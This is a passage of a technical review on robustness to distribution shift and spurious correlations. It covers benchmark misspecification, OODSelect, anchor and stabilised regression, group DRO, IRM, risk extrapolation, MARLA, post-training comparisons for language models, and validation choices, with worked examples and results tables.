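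Networks trained on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label, show this effect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes three domains, +90%, +80% and −90%, where the sign gives the direction of the relation between colour and label. Standard methods had high accuracy on the first two domains and poor accuracy on the third, where the relation is reversed. Adding a +70% domain left worst-case accuracy far below the median. Adding a −80% domain brought the two much closer, because another domain now had the reversed relation. The choice of domains in a benchmark can therefore determine whether the failure appears.

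Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, known as accuracy on the line, should not occur when their condition holds, so they can check existing benchmarks for it. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, they checked image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, and found the correlation in many of them. To build better tests, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change spurious relations.

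However, whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. If a hospital's future patients will resemble those in a benchmark where out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy, the benchmark is a good guide, and the hospital should use the most accurate model. The misspecification argument undermines the broader conclusion that models which pass these tests would also perform well if a spurious relation reversed.

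### Searching for cases that the average hides

The model with the higher average accuracy can be the less robust one when a test set mixes cases where a spurious cue helps with cases where it misleads. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ERM with IRM, a training method meant to discourage reliance on spurious features, on text in which a cue about an actor predicts the label. When the cue agreed with the label, ERM was 87.0% accurate and IRM 72.6%. When it contradicted the label, ERM fell to 57.4% and IRM only to 67.1%. On text without the cue, ERM was 75.9% accurate and IRM 71.6%. If the three conditions count equally, ERM has the higher average, 73.4% against 70.4%, but it is almost 10 points worse when the cue is misleading.

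Most benchmarks don't label their misleading cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, therefore developed OODSelect, which searches for them. The researchers train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and record which OOD examples each one gets right. OODSelect then looks for a subset of a chosen size *S* on which higher ID accuracy goes most consistently with lower accuracy:

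$$\min_{\mathbf{s}\in\{0,1\}^d}\ \text{corr}\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\mathbf{s}}\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j=S.$$

Here *d* is the number of OOD examples, and *s_j* is 1 if example *j* is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Each accuracy term is a list of probit-scaled accuracies, one per model. There are too many subsets to check them all, so the software allows each *s_j* to take any value between 0 and 1, gradually adjusts these values to lower the correlation, and adds a penalty if their sum differs from *S*.

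In one experiment, 1,800 models were trained to distinguish X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none. The training X-rays came from four collections, and the 71,433 out-of-distribution (OOD) X-rays came from a fifth. Across the models, in-distribution (ID) accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all the OOD X-rays, but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000 of them. On that subset, models with higher ID accuracy tended to be less accurate.

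For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues report as having a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It uses their detailed results, which put the X-ray correlation at −0.46 instead of −0.60. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| OOD data | Subset's share | Correlation, all data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
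|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects (VLCS) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife (Terra Incognita) | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In PACS, by contrast, there is little evidence of a conflict. A determined search found only 250 of its 3,929 sketches, and their rank correlation is positive. The rank correlation is also positive for the large subset from hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, which is true of the X-rays but not of every row.

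### Does searching guarantee a bad subset?

A search through 71,433 X-rays could find a subset on which the better models do worse just by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested for this in several ways. They chose each subset using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and calculated the reported correlation on the remaining 20%. A subset that only reflected chance patterns in the first 60% should not produce a strong negative correlation in models that the search never used. In a stricter version, the search and test models came from different families of architecture. This changed the strength of the X-ray correlations but not the conclusion.

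In random subsets of the same size (55,000 X-rays), the correlation stayed at 0.84, so reducing the amount of data does not reverse it.

The third control was a subset of the examples that models most often got wrong, to test whether OODSelect was simply finding hard images. With 30,000 X-rays, OODSelect's subset had a correlation of −0.99, while the most-misclassified subset had a correlation of 0.26. For very small subsets, the most-misclassified examples gave a correlation of zero, probably because every model got them wrong and accuracy didn't vary. At some intermediate sizes the correlation was negative, reaching −0.44 with 7,500 X-rays, so difficulty may explain part of the effect.

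These controls make it unlikely that the subsets reflect chance differences between models, but they all use the same OOD images, so they do not show that a new sample of patients would contain a similar group. Wrong labels could also contribute. If an X-ray that shows disease is labeled "no finding", a better model is more likely to give the true answer and have it marked wrong.

A few examples can also produce a strong negative correlation across a much larger subset. Suppose every model classifies the same 90 of 100 images correctly, and three models, ordered from least to most accurate overall, classify eight, five and two of the other ten correctly. Their accuracies on the whole subset are 98%, 95% and 92%, an almost perfect negative correlation caused entirely by ten images. The X-ray result therefore does not mean that better models are worse for three quarters of patients. The correlation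 also does not measure how much accuracy is lost. A model that gains 8 percentage points on a quarter of patients and loses 1 point on the rest is still 1.25 points more accurate overall.

The selected X-rays differ somewhat from the rest. 68% of them fall in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the whole OOD set, and they also differ in sex and race. For the photographs, the researchers asked language and vision models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent. Without a usable description, a hospital can't easily tell which of its own patients belong to the group.

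Choosing the images farthest from the training data, as measured with CLIP's features, also failed to find these subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the resulting correlations were often positive. As with the unmarked cancers, a more accurate model can do worse on cases that look familiar.

The evidence supports only the claim that a rising line can coexist with groups of cases on which models with higher ID accuracy consistently do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that the rising line is "often" an artefact of averaging, but the "can be" in their conference abstract fits the results better.

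### A trade-off in vision-language models

It is unclear whether large models trained on varied data avoid this conflict. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested pretrained vision-language models without further training, correlations on the OODSelect subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the ID and OOD images may both have been new to these models or both in their training data.

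Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested such models more directly. They started with 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to find errors that a spurious feature seemed to explain. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" when the picture shows sunshine. They then generated images with and without the suspected feature, and kept a case only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cases, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones.

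On the original images, all 15 models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are partly due to selection, since GPT-4o had answered every original question wrong.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the cases and tested them on types of spurious feature left out of the fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on the original images from these unseen cases ("misleading") and on ordinary questions.

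| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading | Qwen, ordinary | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary images | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original misleading images | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

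Fine-tuning on synthetic misleading images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on new misleading cases but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. In a further experiment, increasing the share of misleading cases in the training data steadily strengthened both effects. Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on spurious features for some of their ordinary performance, which would help explain the trade-off.

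The use of synthetic images may also explain the loss. Fine-tuning on ordinary images did little damage, so further training alone does not account for it, but those images were not synthetic. A model trained only on cases where the obvious answer is wrong might also learn to avoid obvious answers, which would hurt it whenever they are right. The trade-off was not universal, since the original misleading images improved Qwen by about 10 points without lowering its score on ordinary questions. Each test used only about 25 original misleading images, so small differences between the scores mean little.

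Which version of Qwen is more accurate on average depends on how often misleading cases occur. The version trained only on synthetic misleading images gains 43.2 points on these cases and loses 14.0 on ordinary ones, so its average accuracy is higher only if misleading cases make up more than about a quarter of all questions. For Llama, the threshold is about 30%. If each version is judged by the lower of its scores on misleading and ordinary cases, the best Qwen is still the one trained only on synthetic misleading images (67.2%), but the best Llama is the one trained on the mixture (64.7%).

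## How can training give up some accuracy for robustness?

Yang and colleagues could trade accuracy on ordinary questions for accuracy on misleading ones only indirectly, by changing the mix of fine-tuning images. Several training methods control this trade-off directly, with a parameter that sets how large a shift the model should withstand. These methods are easiest to understand in linear regression, where simple algebra gives the exact drop in accuracy.

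### The trade-off in a linear example

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how severe a patient's infection will become, *Y*. It knows the patient's exposure to the germ, *X*₁, and has a laboratory reading that rises with severity, *X*₂. In suitable units,

$$Y = X_1 + e,\qquad X_2 = Y + n + d,$$

where *e* and *n* are independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The number *d* is an offset in the laboratory's equipment. It is 0 in the training data but may differ in other hospitals.

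The reading carries information about *e*, which exposure alone does not reveal. A model can use it by predicting *X*₁ + *w*(*X*₂ − *X*₁), where *w* is the weight on the reading. The prediction misses *Y* by (1 − *w*)*e* − *wn* − *wd*, so the mean squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2(1+d^2).$$

| Weight on the reading | Training (*d*² = 0) | *d*² = 2 | *d*² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
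| *w* = 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| *w* = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The most predictive model has *w* = 0.5. If the squared offset *d*² can be as large as 2, the model with *w* = 0.25 has a lower worst-case error, 0.75 compared with 1.0 for *w* = 0.5. A model that ignores the reading has the same error at every offset, but that error is lower than the error for *w* = 0.25 only when *d*² exceeds 6.

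The best weight for any limit on the shift follows from the formula. If *d*² can take any value up to *D*, the worst case is *d*² = *D*, because the error grows with *d*². Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives −2(1 − *w*) + 2*w*(1 + *D*) = 0, so

$$w = \frac{1}{2+D}.$$

When *D* is 0, this is the most predictive model, and as *D* grows the weight falls towards 0. The training error exceeds its minimum by 2(*w* − 0.5)², so reducing *w* from 0.5 to 0.4 adds only 0.02, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.18. In this example, a little robustness can therefore add almost nothing to the training error, but complete protection doubles it.

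### Anchor regression

In practice, nobody hands the developer a formula for how the inputs shift. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, estimate the likely directions of shift from differences within the training data. Their method needs an anchor, a variable that influences the data from outside, such as which hospital or experimental batch each example came from. If *r* is the prediction error *Y* − *X*ᵀ*b* of a linear model with coefficients *b*, anchor regression chooses *b* to minimise

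$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-P_A r)^2\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P_A r)^2\bigr],$$

where *P_A r* is the part of the error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. When the anchor is the hospital, *P_A r* is simply the average error in each hospital.

The parameter γ sets the weight on these averages. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. With γ = 0, the method ignores differences between hospitals. As γ approaches infinity, it requires the average error in every hospital to be zero, which is the instrumental variables method that economists use to estimate causal effects.

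Suppose half the training patients in the linear example come from a hospital with an offset of +1 and half from one with an offset of −1. The average errors are then −*w* and +*w*, and the objective is (1 − *w*)² + *w*² + γ*w*². It is smallest at *w* = 1/(2 + γ), which is the best weight for shifts with *d*² up to γ.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this match is general. For any coefficients *b*, the penalised training loss equals the largest mean squared error over a bounded set of shifts. These shifts move the data in the same directions as the anchor did in training, up to √γ times as far. The theorem assumes that all relations are linear and that a shift adds something to the variables without changing the noise.

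The guarantee therefore depends on varied training data. If both hospitals had an offset of 0, the hospital would explain none of the error, and no value of γ would reduce *w*. If the offsets were ±0.1, covering shifts up to *d*² = 2 would require γ = 200. With a limited sample, a penalty that large would also magnify chance differences between the hospitals.

Varied data also help ordinary training. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) analyses a linear model with the same structure and finds that least squares on the pooled data gives the reading a weight of 1/(2 + *V*), where *V* is the variance of the offset across domains. This weight is already small when the data come from hospitals with very different equipment. Methods like anchor regression are most useful when the shifts after deployment will be larger than those in training.

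Knowing the causal effect doesn't always remove the need to choose a range of shifts. In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, a hidden variable affects both the input and the outcome. When the input shifts by 1.8, the mean squared error is 5.0 for the true causal coefficient, 4.7 for least squares, and 4.3 for anchor regression with γ = 5. At a shift of 5, the errors are 5.0, 14.3 and 6.1, so the causal coefficient is the most accurate. But in another example, where the hidden variable itself shifts, the causal coefficient does worse than both other methods at every size of shift, because it protects against changes in the inputs but not against changes in an unmeasured cause.

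### Stabilised regression

Anchor regression reduces the weight on an unreliable variable. Stabilised regression, the method of Pfister and colleagues, looks for sets of variables that are reliable and drops the rest. A set *S* of variables is generalisable if the expected outcome given those variables is the same function in every domain:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y_j\mid X_j^S=x)=\mathbb{E}(Y_k\mid X_k^S=x)\quad\text{for all domains } j \text{ and } k.$$

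Among such sets, the method prefers those that predict best. It needs this second requirement because always predicting the average outcome is useless, even though it is perfectly stable when that average never changes.

We can add a third variable to the linear example, *X*₃ = *Y* + *m*, where *m* is another noise term with variance 1. *X*₃ might be a temperature reading from a thermometer that works the same way everywhere. The table compares the best predictor for each of three sets of variables when the training data have no offset.

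| Variables used | Training error | Error at *d*² = 2 | Error at *d*² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exposure and temperature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exposure, temperature and reading | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.44 |

Exposure and temperature form the stable blanket, Pfister and colleagues' term for the most predictive set of variables whose relation to the outcome holds across domains. Temperature is an effect of the illness, but it belongs in the set because no shift affects it directly. Restricting the model to causes of the outcome would double its error without making it more stable.

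In general, the stable blanket lies between the direct causes of *Y* and the Markov blanket, which is the smallest set that contains all the available information about *Y*. If nothing changes across domains, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket. If shifts can affect every variable except *Y*, it contains only the direct causes. The theory assumes that no shift changes how *Y* arises from its causes.

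To find these variables from data, the method fits a separate regression for each candidate set and scores it for stability across domains and for accuracy. It then averages the predictions from all sets that pass both thresholds, to account for uncertainty about which sets are stable. With 30 variables there are more than a billion possible sets, so large problems require a way to narrow the search.

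Pfister and colleagues applied the method to protein measurements for 3,939 genes in the livers of mice on low-fat or high-fat diets. Their outcome was one gene known to help produce cholesterol. The method recovered many other genes in the same pathway and separated those whose relation to the outcome held on both diets from those whose relation changed.

Like anchor regression, the method can only learn from shifts that occurred in the training data. If every training hospital had the same equipment, the laboratory reading would pass the stability test. Both methods also need meaningful variables to weight or remove. A single pixel has no stable relation to a diagnosis, so a neural network must learn features and how reliable they are at the same time.

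### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the worst-case idea directly to a network's training loss. The developer divides the training data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and suspected spurious feature. If *P_g* is the distribution of group *g*, training minimises

$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

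This also covers every mixture of the groups, because a mixture's average loss cannot exceed the loss of its worst group.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that training a large network with group DRO, instead of minimizing average loss, often makes little difference. Such a network can classify every training example correctly, including those in the rarest group. Its average and worst-group training losses are then both close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. The network still does badly on new examples from the rarest group.

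The tests used Waterbirds, CelebA (with hair colour as the label) and MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In MultiNLI, words like "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. The table gives average accuracy on familiar data, then accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
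| ERM, full training | 97.3% / 60.0% | 94.8% / 41.1% | 82.5% / 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full training | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.7% / 41.1% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 93.8% / 6.7% | 94.6% / 25.0% | 82.8% / 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% / 86.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

After full training, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. It helped on all three datasets when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could fit every training example. Early stopping lowered ERM's accuracy on the worst group in the two image datasets, probably because a network that cannot fit every example does best on average by fitting the common ones.

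On CelebA, early-stopped group DRO had 3.0 points lower average accuracy than fully trained ERM but 47.2 points higher accuracy on the worst group. Blond men, the smallest group, make up less than 1% of the training images, so even a gain of that size for them would add less than half a point to the average. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on large weights improved worst-group accuracy almost as much as early stopping and lost less average accuracy, reaching 84.6% on the worst group and 96.6% on average. The same kind of penalty did not help the language model on MultiNLI.

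Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points for the smallest group, which has 56 training images, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's size and *C* is a constant that the developer tunes. The added term is ten times larger for a group of 56 than for a group of 5,600, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

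### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training domains, but the shift that occurs may not be one of those mixtures. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under technical conditions, Group DRO's solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domains' losses. If a spurious feature helps prediction in every training domain, no such weighting will make a model ignore it.

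Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), uses differences between domains in how strongly a feature predicts the label. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally strongly, whereas the relation between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. Pooling and shuffling the photographs destroys the information about which relations vary.

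IRM looks for features Φ on which one final classifier *h* is the best possible in every domain at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,h}\ \sum_j R_j(h\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\in\arg\min_{h'}R_j(h'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every domain } j,$$

where *R_j* is the expected loss in domain *j*. Each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this very hard to solve for a network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1:

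$$\min_f\ \sum_j\left[R_j(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial s}R_j(s f)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The penalty tests whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number *s* slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in any domain. If it would, the model isn't optimal in that domain. A larger λ gives this test more weight relative to accuracy.

Their main example has the same structure as the infection example, except that the domains differ in the noisiness of the illness rather than in the laboratory's offset. The variance of both *X*₁ and *e* is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best weight on *X*₂ is 10/11 in the first domain and 20/21 in the second. If a model is optimal in the first domain, multiplying its outputs by about 1.02 would minimize its error in the second, so training penalizes it. A model that uses *X*₁ alone needs no such correction in either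 domain.

### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) starts from differences in loss between domains. If a model has losses of 0.1 and 0.2 in two training domains, a similar but larger shift might produce a loss of 0.3. The minimax version of risk extrapolation therefore minimises

$$\max_{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m=1,\ \lambda_j\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j R_j(f).$$

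If λ_min is 0, this is the worst training domain, as in group DRO. If λ_min is −1, the losses of 0.1 and 0.2 receive weights of −1 and 2, which gives 0.3. More negative values extrapolate further and put more pressure on the model to have equal losses everywhere. The paper found a second version simpler and more stable. It adds a penalty on the variance of the losses,

$$\sum_j R_j(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\bigr),$$

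so β = 0 is ordinary training, and a very large β only makes the losses equal.

Equal losses are the wrong goal when some domains are inherently noisier. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, predicting with *X*₁ alone has an error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while predicting with the spurious variable *X*₂ alone has an error of 1 in both. The variance penalty therefore favours relying entirely on *X*₂. Arjovsky and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier methods that look for prediction errors with the same distribution in every domain.

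### Which differences each method detects

The methods respond to different kinds of variation between training domains. The table shows the weight on *X*₂ that each method gives in the two versions of the linear example when its penalty is as strong as possible. The ideal weight is 0 in both versions if the offset can become arbitrarily large in other domains.

| Method | Offsets of +1 and −1 | Noise variances of 10 and 20 |
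|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Anchor regression | 0 | 0.94 |
| Group DRO | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| IRMv1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Risk extrapolation (variance) | 0.33 | 1 |

Anchor regression detects the offsets because they change the average error in each hospital, but it misses differences in noise alone because the averages stay identical. IRMv1 and risk extrapolation miss the offsets because +1 and −1 have the same effect on the squared error. A developer who knows how the domains differ can choose a method accordingly. Otherwise, a strong penalty may have no effect or, as in the last row, make the model worse.

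IRMv1 also has weaknesses that don't appear in a two-variable example. Its penalty gives only one equation per domain. With ten coefficients and two training domains, many models will typically satisfy both equations, and most of them will use spurious features. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a result that IRMv1 is guaranteed to find the best invariant classifier in a linear setting only if there are more training domains than spurious features. With fewer domains, it can fail catastrophically even when its penalty is close to zero.

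Some of these failures come from IRMv1, the simplified version of IRM, rather than from IRM itself. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) distinguishes the two, and *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) notes that they can behave differently, with IRMv1 failing even on simple problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) points out that the ideal invariant predictor is a stationary point of IRM and several variants. Training that reaches this predictor has no gradient to move it away, but it may settle on a different predictor first.

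Large networks also cause the problem that Sagawa and colleagues found with group DRO. A network that fits all its training labels has almost no loss in any domain. Rescaling its outputs then hardly changes the loss, and the loss hardly varies between domains, so both penalties are close to zero whatever features the network uses. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reports an argument by risk extrapolation's creators that the method is robust to covariate shift where IRM can easily fail, but this advantage also depends on losses that differ between domains.

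### Where the error arises

When one of these methods fails on a new domain, the test error alone doesn't reveal whether the network's features or its final classifier are at fault. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the two by measuring four errors:

1. The trained model's error on the training domains.
2. The error on the new domain of the best final layer for that domain, using the network's existing features.
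3. The error on the new domain of one final layer fitted to the training and new domains together.
4. The trained model's actual error on the new domain.

Suppose these errors are 2%, 7%, 12% and 20%. Of the 20 points of error, 2 arise because the model fits its training data imperfectly, and 5 because its features lose information needed in the new domain. Another 5 arise because the features arrange the classes differently in the old and new domains, so one final layer cannot classify both well. The remaining 8 arise because training produced a worse final layer than the features allowed. The diagnosis needs labels from the new domain, so it is more useful for research than for deployment.

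Galstyan and colleagues applied it to several methods that try to make features look the same in every domain. On a version of ColoredMNIST with different colours in each domain, most methods made features similar only across the training domains. In new domains, the features still separated the digits, but the final layer no longer matched them, and the error usually exceeded 80%. One method, which penalises statistical dependence between features and domains, made the features similar everywhere when its penalty was strong enough, and its test error was then 9%, equal to its training error. Stronger penalties removed useful features as well as colour.

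On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, by contrast, even ordinary training gradually made the hospitals' features more alike and less useful at new hospitals. The features lost information that no final layer could recover, and this loss was the largest source of error in the models that performed well.

The team therefore took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features and trained only a final layer. This reduced error at the test hospital to 7.7%, from 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. Removing the penalty on large weights reduced it further, to 7.0%. On the same frozen features, group DRO had an error of 7.8% and IRM 8.1%. The best final layer the team could find, using labels from the new hospitals, had an error of 6.2%, so a robust objective had little room to improve the result.

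The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, since the frozen network also had a different architecture and had learned from many more images. Galstyan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether making the hospitals' features alike causes the loss of information. But their results count against treating domain-independent features as a goal in themselves, because the frozen features differed clearly between hospitals and still worked better.

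### When nobody knows the groups

Group DRO also needs someone to name the groups, and accuracy can fall on a group they leave out. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that any division into groups contains at least one group whose omission makes group DRO unreliable. When that group is left out, either ERM already solves the group DRO problem for the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The proof doesn't imply that every omission does harm.

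Their own method, MARLA, uses the model's mistakes in place of group labels. The developer trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and applies it to the other 20%. If *p_i* is the probability the network gives to the correct label of example *i*, that example receives a weight proportional to

$$e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}.$$

With γ = 4, an example whose correct label received a probability of 5% counts about 37 times as much as one whose correct label received 95%. The software then finds the *k* directions in which the weighted examples' features vary most and stores them as the columns of a matrix *V_k*. Finally, it learns a small correction to the logits that can use only those directions:

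$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^{\top}V_k^{\top}\phi(x),$$

where φ(*x*) is the feature vector and *A* is the only thing trained. With ten directions and two classes, *A* contains just 20 numbers.

The table gives average and worst-group accuracy when no group labels were available for training or for tuning.

| Dataset | ERM | MARLA |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE (heart patients) | 95.1% / 93.3% | 95.8% / 94.2% |
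| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 80.0% / 72.1% | 81.0% / 78.2% |
| Waterbirds | 84.1% / 69.1% | 93.7% / 90.1% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 57.6% | 95.2% / 82.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | 85.4% / 63.2% | 91.4% / 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | 81.0% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 69.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 88.6% / 41.7% | 79.6% / 75.3% |

Only CheXpert shows an obvious trade-off, where average accuracy fell by 9 points and worst-group accuracy rose by almost 34. Some of the other gains in average accuracy are less impressive than they look. The Waterbirds test images don't keep the training set's usual pairing of bird and background, so average accuracy on them doesn't measure accuracy on familiar data. For CivilComments, Gourabathina and colleagues report another ERM model with an average accuracy of 92.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 48.0%. MARLA's average accuracy is about a point lower than that model's.

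Restricting the correction to a few directions seems to be important. When the researchers let it change the whole final layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. A related method that retrains the whole final layer, with extra weight on poorly predicted examples, reached only 52.7% on the worst group in GRACE, compared with 93.3% for plain ERM. Researchers who lack group labels may not notice when an attempt to improve robustness causes drops this large.

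When the researchers revealed only one attribute for tuning, such as race or sex, and then tested on groups defined by other attributes as well, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of nine settings. Methods that use group labels can be better when the developer knows all the relevant groups. On CelebA, with all groups known for tuning, one such method reached 89.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 85.0% for MARLA.

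MARLA can correct only mistakes that appear in its held-out data. If the skin-lesion archive contains a few unmarked cancers that the ink classifier calls harmless, MARLA gives them large weights and may be able to correct the error. It can't restore information that the network's features have discarded, and it gives large weights to mislabelled examples as well as to genuine mistakes.

### Post-training language models

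Developers who adapt a pretrained language model to a task rarely use any of these objectives. They choose between post-training methods designed for other purposes, which may still differ in robustness. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and KTO trains it on answers marked good or bad.

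The team built nine training sets with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples, and trained three Llama models on them, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They then tested the models on broader data. The table gives the models' average accuracy, first with the pattern in 10% of the training examples and then in 90%.

| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
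| Reading questions, preferred answer always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Reading questions, answer never early in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Reading questions, correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Arithmetic, correct answers always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
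| Arithmetic, correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |

In the first row, SFT is both the most predictive method and the least robust. It was about 16 points ahead when the pattern was rare and almost 18 points behind DPO when it was common. The other rows show no such conflict. SFT remained the best on reading questions with the other two patterns, and DPO and KTO remained far better at arithmetic. In several cases, accuracy was slightly higher with more spurious data. Two of the three instruction-following tasks were too hard to be informative, since most scores were close to zero.

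Shuieh and colleagues suggest that models trained with SFT attend more to the passage, while those trained with preference methods separate correct from incorrect reasoning more sharply. A simpler explanation is that SFT probably changed the models much more, since it ran for three passes through the data to DPO's one, with a learning rate about seven times as high. DPO's accuracy on reading questions stayed between 28% and 31% across all the patterns, as one would expect if training had hardly altered the models. A fairer comparison would run each method until it had changed the model by a similar amount, and would also report the original models' accuracy.

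## How should one choose among trained models?

A developer who tries several training methods, each at several settings, can end up with dozens of candidate models and no labelled data from the place where the chosen one will be used. The developer then needs data to compare the candidates on and a rule for picking one from their scores. A different dataset or rule can lead to a different choice of model.

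### Data to select on

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three kinds of validation data. Suppose a developer has labelled X-rays from hospitals A, B and C, and the model will be used in hospital D.

- Training-domain validation holds back some X-rays from A, B and C and picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that D resembles the training hospitals.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each candidate setting three times, omitting a different hospital each time, and averages the accuracy on the omitted hospitals. The developer then retrains the best setting on all three. This assumes that the four hospitals are like random draws from one population of hospitals.
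- Test-domain validation, often called the oracle, uses labelled X-rays from D. A developer in this position has none, but researchers use the oracle to estimate how much better selection could be.

Choosing a model by its performance on held-out training data selects whichever model predicts best in the training domains. In the infection example, this would select a weight of 0.5 on the laboratory reading, however badly the equipment in other hospitals was calibrated. It also tends to select small penalties in methods such as IRM, which are the same as ordinary training when the penalty is zero.

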